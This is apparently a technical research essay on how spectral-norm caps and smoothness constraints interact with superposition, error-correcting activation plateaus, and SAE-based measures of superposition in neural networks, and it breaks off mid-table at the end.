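Five unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane each have an inner product of 0.31 with their two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The total squared overlap is 7.5, the minimum for five unit vectors in two dimensions. With these vectors as the columns of $W$, both singular values are $\sqrt{2.5}$, so the spectral norm is 1.58.

The gain from $x$ to $x'$ depends on which outputs the ReLU lets through. Suppose only the first feature is active, with strength 1. Before the bias, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which leaves the correct reading for the first feature and spurious readings for its two neighbours.

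- If the bias is −0.31 or a little lower, it silences the neighbours. The Jacobian has one nonzero row, $w_1^\top W$, and the local gain is the length of that row, 1.58.
- If the bias is zero, all three outputs respond to small changes. The local gain is 1.58 times the spectral norm of the three corresponding columns, which is 1.345. That comes to about 2.13.

The product of the two layers' spectral norms bounds the gain at 2.5, but no input reaches that bound when the bias is zero or negative, because at most three of the five readings can be positive at once. The bias doesn't change the model's Lipschitz constant. If the first feature has a strength of 2, its neighbours' readings rise to 0.62, a bias of −0.31 no longer keeps their outputs at zero, and the gain is 2.13 again. A study that measured local gain on typical inputs would find the model with the bias smoother, even though its Lipschitz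 constant is the same as that of the model without it.

If $W$ must have a spectral norm of at most 1, the simplest way to meet this limit is to shrink every column to length 0.63. The angles between features stay the same, so the features overlap as much as before relative to their lengths. But the model uses $W$ twice, once to store the features and once to read them, so a feature with strength 1 now gives a reading of only 0.4. The spurious readings of its neighbours shrink in proportion, from 0.31 to 0.12.

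### Two opposed features in one dimension

An even smaller case has two features in one dimension, with $W=(1,\,-1)$. The hidden activation is $x_1-x_2$, and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. The spectral norm of $W$ is $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. But with zero bias, only one output can be positive at a time, so the actual gain is $\sqrt2$.

Shi and colleagues work out when this arrangement is worthwhile. Suppose each feature is independently active, at strength 1, with probability $p$. The model is exact unless both features are active, in which case they cancel and it misses both. Its average squared error is $2p^2$, compared with $p$ for a model that gives the dimension to one feature and ignores the other. The opposed pair is therefore better whenever $p$ is below ½.

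A cap of 1 makes superposition less worthwhile but does not rule it out. Shrinking both columns to 0.71 halves the readings, and the average error becomes $0.5p+1.5p^2$. Sharing now gives a lower error than dropping a feature only when $p$ is below ⅓. If each feature is active 5% of the time, the error is 0.005 for the original pair, 0.029 for the shrunken pair and 0.05 if one feature is dropped. Unequal columns could have a lower error than either shrinking both columns equally or dropping one feature, so the change from sharing to dropping may be gradual.

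### Dropping, shrinking and rearranging

These examples suggest that a network can meet a cap by dropping features, shrinking them or rearranging them. Dropping features reduces superposition, shrinking them leaves it unchanged, and rearranging them changes which features overlap and by how much.

It is less clear which of these would result from training. For a rough comparison, suppose the five features in the plane are equally important and appear one at a time at strength 1, and the bias is zero. The table gives the squared error summed over the five possible inputs.

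| Arrangement | Spectral norm | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, full length | 1.58 | 0.95 |
| Pentagon, shrunk to 0.63 | 1 | 1.95 |
| Two opposed pairs, shrunk to 0.71, fifth feature dropped | 1 | 2.00 |
| Two features at right angles, other three dropped | 1 | 3.00 |

The cap doubles the pentagon's error, but the shrunken pentagon still has less error than dropping three features. This advantage comes from the final ReLU. Without it, the negative interference would also count as error, and the shrunken pentagon's total would be 3.00, the same as for dropping three features.

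However, trained models seem to drop features more readily than this suggests. Liu and colleagues trained the toy model with 1,000 features of varying frequency, in 10 to 100 dimensions, and varied the weight decay. The model represented nearly all the features when weight decay was weak or negative, but only about as many as it had dimensions when weight decay was strong. The column lengths clustered near 0 and 1, so most features were either represented at nearly full strength or missing. The model was most likely to drop rare features.

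Features can also disappear when they are all equally frequent. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained models on 10,000 such features, with about 50 active at a time. When the layer was narrow, the features split into one group whose columns had roughly equal, substantial length and another whose columns were close to zero. Even then, the model always represented more features than it had dimensions.

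Neither experiment imposed a spectral cap, and both differ from the five-feature calculation. Weight decay acts on every column, including those that overlap with nothing, whereas a spectral cap acts on directions that many features share. When 50 features are active at once, their interference adds up, which increases the benefit of removing some of them entirely. A capped model would probably shrink its features if they rarely occurred together and drop more of them if they often did, but this needs testing.

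In a deeper network, a cap that applies only to the matrix that stores the features may have no lasting effect, because the next layer can multiply the readings by 2.5 and recover the full signal, along with the original interference. Capping both layers prevents this. A reading of 0.4 is a fault only when features are sparse. Shi and colleagues compare linear readouts for features that all vary independently at once. For the full-length pentagon, reading with $W^\top$ gives a total error of 7.5 times the variance of one feature, while the best possible linear readout, $0.4W^\top$, gives an error of 3 times that variance.

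### When rearranging features is enough

Rearranging full-length features can lower the spectral norm enough to meet a cap only if the features start out unevenly spread. Suppose three of the five features point in one direction and the other two point at right angles to it. The spectral norm is $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73, so a cap of 1.6 rules out this arrangement but permits the pentagon. In this case the cap helps an interpreter, because it separates features that would otherwise be impossible to tell apart.

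Whether the features move apart can depend on how one enforces the cap. The matrix formed by two unit-length features 60 degrees apart has singular values of 1.22 and 0.71. Spectral normalization to 1 leaves the angle at 60 degrees, a hard cap on the singular values at 1 widens it to about 71 degrees, and projection to an orthogonal matrix widens it to 90 degrees. These are the effects of a single application, and later training may undo or reinforce them.

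No arrangement of five full-length features in a plane has a spectral norm below 1.58. To go lower, a network has to shorten some columns, but correlated features can make up for the lost signal. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) calls this *constructive interference*. Suppose the five features always vary together in a cycle, as the months of a year might, so that their values (measured from their averages) are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, or a cyclic shift of them. In the shrunken pentagon, the first feature's own column contributes 0.4 to its reading and the other four columns contribute 0.6, which adds up to the correct value of 1. The cap then causes no error in the readings, because the data vary in only two dimensions.

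Prieto and colleagues point out that storing features the usual way, with full-length columns and a ReLU to filter the interference, requires $\|W\|_F^2$ to be about $m$. When the data mostly vary along $d$ directions, a model can instead project onto those directions, which requires only $\|W\|_F^2=d$. They argue that weight decay favours this lower-norm solution. A projection also has a spectral norm of exactly 1, so a cap of 1 should favour it too.

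One study tested the effect of weight decay on models that reconstructed which words appeared in Wikipedia passages. The vocabulary was the 10,000 most frequent words left after removing common ones such as prepositions. Models with few dimensions placed related words close together. This clustering faded as the number of dimensions grew, but adding weight decay brought it back. Related words helped the model reconstruct each other. For example, the presence of "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas".

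In a smaller experiment with 12 features that varied in a cycle, a model with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposed pairs when it had six to ten. Full-length pairs have a spectral norm of 1.41, so capping the norm at 1 might make the model keep the circle even with six or more dimensions.

It isn't obvious that this rearrangement would make the model easier to interpret. Grouping related features makes the layout more meaningful, but their directions also overlap more. Shi and colleagues note that a method designed to find a separate direction for every feature may count such merging as a failure.

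### Feature capacity and the spectral theory

So far, the bounds have concerned totals over all the features. To see what a cap does to a single feature, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, provide a useful measure. The *capacity* of feature $i$ is

$$C_i=\frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes $j=i$. One can read it as the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. It is 1 if the feature overlaps with no other and falls towards 0 as the overlap grows. The capacities of all the features add up to at most $d$. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "dimensionality". Capacity does not change if one scales or rotates the whole of $W$, so each feature in the pentagon has a capacity of 0.4 both before and after shrinking.

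Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, rewrite capacity in terms of singular values:

$$C_i=\frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\kappa_i},$$

where $\kappa_i$ is a weighted average of the squared singular values of $W$. The weights are the shares of $w_i$'s squared length that lie along each singular direction. An average can't exceed the largest value it includes, so a cap of $K$ on the spectral norm guarantees that

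$$C_i\ \ge\ \frac{\|w_i\|^2}{K^2}.$$

With gain capped at 1, any feature that the layer still represents at full length (a column of length 1) must have a capacity of 1, which means it is at right angles to all the others. This is the strongest argument from the toy model that smoothness could make features cleaner.

The guarantee weakens quickly for shorter columns, though. If a column has length 0.9 instead of the full 1, its feature gives a reading of 0.81 when active. Another feature with a column of length 0.44 can lie in exactly the same direction. When that second feature is active, the first gives a spurious reading of 0.39, nearly half as strong as its true signal.

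Ivanov and colleagues also trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, and found that the capacities nearly always added up to about $d$. They prove, as do Scherlis and colleagues, that if the total is exactly $d$, the features must divide into groups that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces, with the same singular value in every direction within a group. The shapes that Elhage and colleagues saw in trained models are groups of this kind.

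| Group | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature | Spectral norm at full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.58 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 0.375 | 1.63 |

Scaling one of these groups down to a spectral norm of 1 leaves each feature with a reading equal to its capacity, so features in more crowded groups become weaker.

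A layer's spectral norm equals that of its most crowded group of features, so a gradually tightening cap affects the most crowded groups first. If a layer contains a pentagon, an opposed pair and some features with dimensions of their own, a hard cap of 1.5 shrinks only the pentagon. Lowering the cap to 1 also shrinks the pair, but the dedicated features keep their full strength. Spectral normalization to 1 instead divides the entire matrix by 1.58, so even a feature that overlapped with nothing now gives a reading of 0.4. A hard cap therefore seems better for discouraging superposition specifically.

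Real layers may not divide into such neat groups. Ivanov and colleagues have confirmed only in toy models that the capacities add up to $d$. The lower bound on each feature's capacity doesn't depend on this, but the account of which groups shrink first does.

### Why a spectral cap does not favour neurons

Cleaner feature directions need not produce cleaner neurons. If $Q$ is any rotation of the $d$-dimensional space, the rotated features are the columns of $QW$, and

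$$(QW)^\top(QW)=W^\top Q^\top QW=W^\top W.$$

The rotation leaves every singular value, column length, overlap and capacity unchanged. A layer with one feature on each neuron therefore has the same spectral norm as a rotated version in which every neuron mixes all the features. Any constraint that depends only on singular values, including any constraint on the spectral norm, treats both layers the same. This is also true if gain is measured by root-mean-square size, because that is ordinary length divided by a constant.

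Other norms do depend on the choice of axes. The table compares two features, each aligned exactly with its own neuron, with the same features rotated by 45 degrees.

| Norm of $W$ | On the neurons | Rotated by 45° | A limit favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 1 | 1 | neither |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 1.41 | 1.41 | neither |
| Sum of absolute entries | 2 | 2.83 | alignment |
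| Largest row sum of absolute entries | 1 | 1.41 | alignment |
| Largest absolute entry | 1 | 0.71 | mixing |

The largest row sum is also a Lipschitz constant if we measure a change by its largest entry instead of its length. So a smoothness constraint can favour monosemantic neurons if it uses the right norm. But a limit on individual entries works against them, because a feature spread over many neurons needs only a small weight on each. Whether a claim about "Lipschitz" networks and neurons holds therefore depends on the norm as well as the size of the bound.

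The spectral norm can also be the same whether features share dimensions in many small groups or in one large group. For example, 200 full-length features in 100 dimensions could form 100 opposed pairs, each in its own dimension, or a single group spread evenly over all 100 dimensions. In both cases the spectral norm is 1.41 and every feature can have a capacity of 0.5. The difference matters because, as Scherlis and colleagues explain, with many small groups one can choose axes so that each neuron mixes only a few features, whereas in one large group the neurons mix many.

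A spectral cap might still affect neurons indirectly. In the toy model, rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the output, because the ReLU comes only after $W^\top$. If each hidden neuron has its own ReLU, rotation does change the output, and the cap can change which solution has the lowest training loss. For instance, the cap might make the network drop features until it has no more features than neurons, and the ReLUs might then favour putting each remaining feature on its own neuron.

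## Why removing interference may need steep responses

When features in a deep network share dimensions, interference between them builds up from layer to layer unless the network keeps removing it. The main argument against smoothness constraints is that removing interference takes a steep response, which a cap on gain rules out.

### The slope argument

Suppose a unit reads the strength of one feature. If the feature is absent, interference puts the reading somewhere between 0 and ε. If the feature is present, the reading is 1. The unit should output 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so its output has to rise by 1 while the reading rises from ε to 1. Somewhere in between, its slope must be at least

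$$\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

For ε = 0.3 this is 1.43. Twelve such layers in a row allow a worst-case gain of $1.43^{12}$, or about 72.

A ReLU with a threshold of 0.3 and a slope of 1.43 removes interference of up to 0.3, but it amplifies errors in the readings of present features. If a feature's reading starts at 0.99 instead of 1, the shortfall grows by a factor of 1.43 in each layer, and after twelve layers the reading is 0.28. To remove these errors too, the unit must also be flat near 1, for example by sending every reading above 0.7 to 1. It then has to rise from 0 to 1 between readings of 0.3 and 0.7, which takes a slope of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)=2.5$. Twelve of these units in sequence have a worst-case gain of about 60,000, but only for readings very close to 0.5, and the gain is zero near 0 and 1.

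The argument also applies to whole layers. Take two clean activation vectors a distance $D$ apart, and suppose a layer maps every point within a distance $r$ of either vector to that vector. The closest points of the two neighbourhoods are $D-2r$ apart, and the layer maps them to points $D$ apart, so its Lipschitz constant is at least $D/(D-2r)$, whatever its architecture. A 1-Lipschitz layer can still map each neighbourhood to a single point, but those two points are at most $D-2r$ apart. For example, if $D=1$ and $r=0.3$, the clean vectors for "present" and "absent" are 1 apart before a 1-Lipschitz layer of this kind and at most 0.4 apart after it.

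Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use a steep filter of this kind. They study networks that compute logical ANDs of true-or-false features while both the inputs and the results are in superposition. Errors can grow exponentially if one AND layer directly follows another, so they put a correction layer in between. It applies the function

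$$3\,\bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac13)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac23)\bigr],$$

which is 0 up to ⅓, rises with slope 3, and stays at 1 from ⅔ onwards. (The full version repeats this step to round to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.) With these layers, a network of width $d$ can carry out sparse logical circuits roughly $d^{1.5}$ wide and very deep.

The logic doesn't need a gain above 1. For clean inputs of 0 or 1, AND is the smaller of the two inputs, and taking the smaller input is 1-Lipschitz. The extra gain is for removing interference. However, Hänni and colleagues' result is a construction, so it doesn't show that trained networks correct errors this way.

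### Rescaling, fewer features and wider layers

A network can shrink its signals and rescale them later instead of responding steeply at each layer, provided the interference shrinks along with the signal. For example, a 1-Lipschitz threshold that removes interference of 0.3 lowers a present feature from 1 to 0.7. If the interference shrinks in proportion, the feature has 1.4% of its original strength after twelve layers, and multiplying by 72 restores it. If the interference stays at 0.3, the feature falls to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 and disappears in the fourth layer. The rescaling step itself has a gain of 72, so the smoothness constraint must exempt the layer that does it. A classifier could skip the rescaling because only the order of its scores matters, but a language model needs large differences between scores to make confident predictions.

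Another reply is that the network could have less interference to remove. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much interference to expect when feature directions are random. With $k$ features active in $d$ dimensions, the spurious reading of an inactive feature is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$, and the largest among many inactive features is several times that. The table uses the paper's formulas for the largest spurious reading and the slope argument for the other two columns.

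| Dimensions | Features active at once | Features in total | Largest spurious reading | Slope needed | Gain over 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 16 | 1,000,000 | 0.30 | 1.42 | 69 |
| 4,096 | 16 | 10,000 | 0.23 | 1.30 | 24 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 1.17 | 7 |
| 16,384 | 16 | 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 1.17 | 7 |

Making the layer four times wider helps as much as having a quarter as many features active at once, and both help more than dropping 99% of the features. Getting the twelve-layer gain down to 2 would take about 115,000 dimensions, which is 28 times the original width but still far fewer than a million. So superposition is compatible with low gain, but the combination needs much more width. A network that can't grow wider would be under pressure to keep fewer features active at once, which interpretability researchers might welcome.

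These figures are for typical inputs. If the active features are those whose directions overlap most with the feature being read, interference grows in proportion to $k$ instead of $\sqrt{k}$. Li and colleagues show that computing the AND of every pair of features correctly for every possible set of active features takes a width of order $k^2\log m$, compared with $k\log m$ for typical sets.

Making the layer wider also doesn't move "present" and "absent" further apart. Even when the layer is wide enough for every AND to be correct, a change of length about 1 in the right direction can flip one AND, while the whole activation vector has length about $\sqrt{k}$.

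### Activation plateaus in language models

If trained language models filter interference in this way, their response to a gradual change in early-layer activations should be flat, then steep, then flat again. Researchers call the flat parts *activation plateaus*. To look for them, they take the activations that two prompts produce in an early layer, move gradually from one to the other, and measure how far the activations in a late layer move.

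Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, did this for OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the smallest Qwen2 model, going from "The house at the end of the street was very" to "The house at the end of the street was in" gave two flat stretches with a sharp jump between them. Going from "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" gave a nearly straight line. They interpreted the flat stretches as *stable regions*, each containing activations that lead to similar predictions.

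Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. Models with random weights responded almost linearly, so training produces the plateaus. The jump was gentler when the change began at the seventh layer instead of the first, as one would expect if each layer steepens it a little. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

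Their measure of steepness is a poor guide to absolute gain, because they divided each curve by its total change. A larger model could have a sharper curve and still amplify changes less overall. The curve's shape also depends on how the change in output is measured. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, warn that KL divergence, a common measure of the difference between two predictions, gives a step-like curve even when one changes the activations right before the output, where no layers remain to create a plateau. They therefore measured distances between activations, and found that the response before the jump sloped gently rather than being completely flat.

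Giglemiani and colleagues also tested whether plateaus surround any plausible combination of features. They built synthetic activations by replacing the active SAE latents of a real activation with others that were active about as often. In a more careful version, they also matched how much the latents' directions overlapped. They then moved from each starting point towards a random activation and recorded the point at which the final layer had changed by a set amount.

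The model's response was flattest around real activations. It was no flatter around the carefully constructed synthetic activations than around random points with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and it was less flat around the simpler synthetic activations. This is hard to reconcile with a filter that cleans each feature separately, since such a filter should protect any sparse combination of features. Either SAE latents are poor stand-ins for the model's features, or the model protects familiar combinations of features rather than individual ones.

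*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in three newer and larger models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Two activations from real text generally lay in separate regions of low gain, or *basins*, with a barrier of high gain between them. Two synthetic activations usually shared a basin. The gain at a single activation did not distinguish real from synthetic, but the height of the barrier between two activations did so almost perfectly. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to MLP blocks, as do Shinkle and Heimersheim in *Activation plateaus* (2025).

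They also tested whether the basins affect behaviour. Adding a suitable vector to Llama's activations on English text makes the model continue in Chinese. With a single strength for this vector, tuned on other text, the model produced a Chinese token 74.8% of the time on web text. Choosing the strength separately for each activation, so that the activation landed at the lowest-gain point of the neighbouring basin, raised this to 77.9%. The improvement is small, but it would be hard to explain if the basins had nothing to do with the model's computation.

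### Feature-specific error correction

Plateaus alone are weak evidence that a model is removing interference. Any model that works well should ignore small, irrelevant changes, whether or not its features are in superposition. A more specific prediction is that the model will respond more to a change along one feature's direction than to a change of the same size spread over several features' directions, because a spread-out change looks like interference.

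Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. They rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction and recorded the angle at which the change in a late layer crossed a threshold. They did this for two directions separately and then for mixtures of the two. If a change has components $v_1$ and $v_2$ along the two directions, their model of the response depends on

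$$w_1|v_1|^p+w_2|v_2|^p,$$

where the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ allow for one direction being more sensitive than the other. If $p$ is 2, a mixture crosses the threshold as easily as a pure direction, after adjusting for those weights. If $p$ is above 2, a mixture has to be larger.

A response with $p=2$ isn't enough for error correction in superposition. In $d$ dimensions it has only $d$ independent axes of sensitivity, so it can't make more than $d$ feature directions all stand out from their mixtures.

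The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Directions | How they were chosen | Mean $p$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| SAE latents | Decoder directions of the most active latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| MELBO | Search for directions with a large downstream effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
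| Random differences | Average difference between unrelated prompts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Principal components | Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |
| Random | Uniformly at random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |

The contrastive result held in all six models. The comparison with random differences is the most convincing, because those directions also come from real activations and lack only a shared concept. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, $p$ fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

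The effect is small, though. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as a pure change, which is about 5% larger at the contrastive median of $p = 2.30$. The true effect may be bigger, because the candidate directions are probably imperfect. In a small artificial network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions whose cosine similarity to the true ones was about 0.8.

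Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also discuss other explanations for plateaus. The model might have learned a general robustness for other reasons, or it might pull activations back towards a lower-dimensional set of familiar ones without treating features as fixed directions. The second explanation seems to fit the GPT-2 and basin results better than a separate filter for each feature does. A high $p$ also isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary searches for directions that maximise $p$, they found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

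None of these experiments shows how much gain the models need. The exponent measures how selective the response is, and a response can be selective without being steep.

### What a cap on gain should do to plateaus

A cap on gain should make plateaus narrower. Suppose two early activations are a distance $D$ apart and lead to late activations a distance $S$ apart. If the layers in between have a gain of at most $K$, the change in output must take up at least $S/K$ of the path, so the flat part can be at most

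$$1-\frac{S}{KD}$$

of the whole. With $S=D$, a cap of 2.5 allows 60% of the path to be flat, a cap of 1.25 allows 20%, and a cap of 1 allows none. The network could keep its plateaus by moving its late activations closer together or its early ones further apart.

This is a prediction, and no published experiment seems to have measured plateaus in a language model with a cap on its gain. The small Shakespeare model that Newhouse and colleagues trained would be a good one to test first, since its Lipschitz bound was below 2. The bound on their larger model is so loose that it would allow almost any plateau.

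Other smoothness constraints should affect plateaus differently. A penalty on local gain near the training data could widen them, because it discourages steepness around real activations but not between them. A limit on curvature works against plateaus more directly, since the response has to bend from flat to steep and back. For example, a response that rises from 0 to 1 between readings of 0.3 and 0.7, and is flat on both sides, must have a second derivative of at least 25 in magnitude somewhere.

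Narrower plateaus would have mixed effects on interpretability. A more linear response should make gradient-based estimates of each component's influence more accurate. But interference the network can no longer remove would reach later layers as many weak activations, making activations less sparse and circuits harder to separate from noise. If the network instead kept fewer features active at once, its activations could become sparser.

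## How superposition is measured, and how smoothness can distort the measurement

To test whether a smoothness constraint reduces superposition, researchers must measure superposition in networks whose true features are unknown. The available measures also depend on other properties that smoothness constraints change, such as activation size, so a measure can rise or fall even when the network represents the same features in the same arrangement.

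### Weight size

The simplest measure is $\|W\|_F^2/d$, the total squared length of the feature directions per dimension. It falls when features shrink, even if they overlap as much as before. For example, shrinking the pentagon of five features to a spectral norm of 1 lowers the measure from 2.5 to 1, which would normally suggest no superposition. Capacity doesn't have this problem, but computing it requires knowing the true feature directions.

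Using an SAE's decoder columns in place of the true directions doesn't help. If the designer fixes the columns' length at 1, the measure equals the number of latents divided by $d$ for any network. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* tested this on SAEs whose column lengths could vary, and got values between 0.1 and 0.7 when the correct values were between 1 and 4.

### Reconstruction error at a fixed L0

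Another approach is to train an SAE on each network, with the same number of active latents, and compare how accurately the SAEs reconstruct their networks' activations. A lower error might mean that the network's features are sparser or interfere less.

The raw squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so doubling them quadruples it. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) reports an average squared error of 0.43 for SAEs on the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, 2.06 on the middle layers and 14.29 on the late layers. Yet the SAEs explained 87% to 90% of the variance in all three groups.

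Explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of reconstruction error to total variance, removes the effect of scale. It still depends on how the variance is divided among directions. Suppose a layer has four perpendicular features that vary independently, with variances of 100, 1, 1 and 1. A reconstruction that uses only the first feature explains 97% of the variance. If a hard cap lowers the first variance to 4, the same reconstruction explains only 57%. An SAE could do somewhat better by choosing which feature to use for each input, but it couldn't reach 97%. The capped layer looks harder to interpret, although it has the same four perpendicular features.

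Each network needs its own SAE, because an SAE trained on the ordinary network would add further error when applied to the smooth one. If an activation moves by $\delta$ and the SAE has Lipschitz constant $L$, the length of the reconstruction error can grow by up to $(1+L)\|\delta\|$. Gupte and colleagues derive this bound for pruning (deleting some of a network's weights), but the argument applies to any change in the activations. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have no finite $L$, because their latents jump as they switch on or off, so even a small shift could cause a large error.

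### Effective features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* proposes a measure that uses the activity of an SAE's latents instead of their weights. Let $p_i$ be latent $i$'s share of the total activity of all latents, summed over many inputs. The number of *effective features* is

$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

where $H$ is the Shannon entropy. If $n$ latents have equal shares, $F$ is $n$, and if the shares are unequal, $F$ is lower. The measure of superposition is $\psi=F/d$, and a value above 1 counts as superposition.

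Suppose a layer represents four features in two dimensions, as two opposed pairs. The features are active equally often but never together, with strengths 4, 2, 1 and 1. An SAE that recovered them exactly would have activity shares of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, which gives an $F$ of 3.36 and a $\psi$ of 1.68.

Multiplying every latent by the same number doesn't change the shares, so the formula for $F$ is independent of scale, but the SAE's training depends on it. With the usual sparsity penalty, an SAE that represents a single feature of strength $a$ minimises $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$, which gives a latent value of $z=a-\lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. The table shows the effect on the four features when $\lambda$ is 1.

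| Activations | Latent values | $F$ | $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no penalty | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 3.36 | 1.68 |
| Original, λ = 1 | 3.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.93 | 1.47 |
| Halved, λ = 1 | 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.75 | 0.88 |

Halving the activations brings $\psi$ below 1, although four features still share two dimensions. Multiplying the activations by $c$ has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient λ by $c$. This could matter a great deal, since the largest activation in Newhouse and colleagues' constrained transformer was nearly 1,000 times smaller than the ordinary baseline's. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, so it largely avoids the problem.

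A smoothness constraint can also raise $F$. If a hard cap changes the strengths from 4, 2, 1 and 1 to 2, 2, 1 and 1, the more even activity raises $F$ from 3.36 to 3.78, before any penalty. A $\psi$ below 1 does not rule out superposition, because $F$ can be smaller than $d$ when a few features account for most of the activity, even if the layer has many more features than dimensions.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* validated $F$ on 100 toy models that each compressed 20 features into 5 neurons and differed in how sparse their features were. It first computed reference values directly from the models' weights, then trained SAEs with 40 latents on the activations alone. The SAE-based values correlated at 0.94 with the reference values. This is good evidence that $F$ can rank networks whose superposition differs because their features differ in sparsity. But the test didn't vary smoothness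 separately, and a high correlation doesn't show that the counts themselves are right.

$F$ also depends on the number of latents in the SAE's dictionary. In a network with 64 hidden neurons, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew from half to sixteen times the layer's width, provided λ was at least 0.1. With λ at 0.01, $F$ kept growing because the SAE split single features into ever finer pieces. With λ at 10, the features disappeared. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, about 21,000 latents were active at some point, but $F$ was 5,600. A figure in the same paper gives about 10,000 for that layer, which is another reason not to treat $F$ as a literal count.

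The paper recommends using $F$ only to compare networks, with identical SAE settings. But identical settings don't make the comparison fair if the activations differ in size, because the same λ suppresses more features in the network with smaller activations. This could affect the paper's comparisons of adversarially trained networks, which all used a λ of 0.1.

### Overlapping directions and dead latents

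These measures also depend on how smooth the SAE itself is. For a given decoder, each activation vector has an *ideal code*, the set of latent values that minimises the SAE's loss. Finding it exactly takes an iterative search, but the SAE's encoder approximates it with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) argues that this approximation fails when decoder directions overlap heavily. If the directions of two active latents have a cosine similarity of $c$, the smallest singular value of the matrix they form is $\sqrt{1-c}$, so a small change in the activations can change the ideal code by $1/\sqrt{1-c}$ times as much. This factor is 1.4 when $c$ is 0.5 and 10 when $c$ is 0.99.

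The encoder's gain can't exceed the spectral norm of its weight matrix, so the encoder needs a spectral norm of at least 10 to follow the second of these codes. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that ordinary training tends not to produce such large weights and instead pushes the inputs of some latents below zero. The ReLU's slope is zero there, so those latents receive no gradient and stay dead. Chaudhry and colleagues call this *feature starvation*.

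Their remedy, the *adaptive elastic net*, changes the loss to

$$\tfrac12\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_i w_i|z_i|+\lambda_2\|z\|^2.$$

The weights $w_i$ are small for latents that are often active, which reduces the shrinkage of real features, and large for latents that rarely are. The last term makes the ideal code smoother. To see why, let $\Delta h$ be a change in the activations, $\Delta z$ the resulting change in the ideal code, and $D$ the decoder matrix. With the weights fixed, the conditions for a minimum imply that

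$$2\lambda_2\|\Delta z\|^2\le\|D\Delta z\|\,\bigl(\|\Delta h\|-\|D\Delta z\|\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $\|D\Delta z\|$ is half of $\|\Delta h\|$, and is then $\|\Delta h\|^2/4$. It follows that

$$\|\Delta z\|\le\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\lambda_2}}\,\|\Delta h\|.$$

The Llama experiments used $\lambda_2 = 10^{-4}$, which gives a bound of about 35. This weak constraint lowers the gain for two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.99 only from 10 to 9.8, but for near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.9999, it lowers the gain from 100 to 33. Even so, Chaudhry and colleagues found that training often collapsed when they used the adaptive weights without the $\lambda_2$ term. A larger $\lambda_2$ would tighten the bound but spread activity over many latents, so the code would no longer be sparse. The bound applies to the ideal code, and the trained encoder may behave differently.

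The table compares the elastic net with TopK SAEs. The synthetic data came from a dictionary whose directions all shared a large common component.

| Activations | Approximate L0 | Dead latents: TopK | Dead latents: elastic net | Variance explained: TopK | Variance explained: elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
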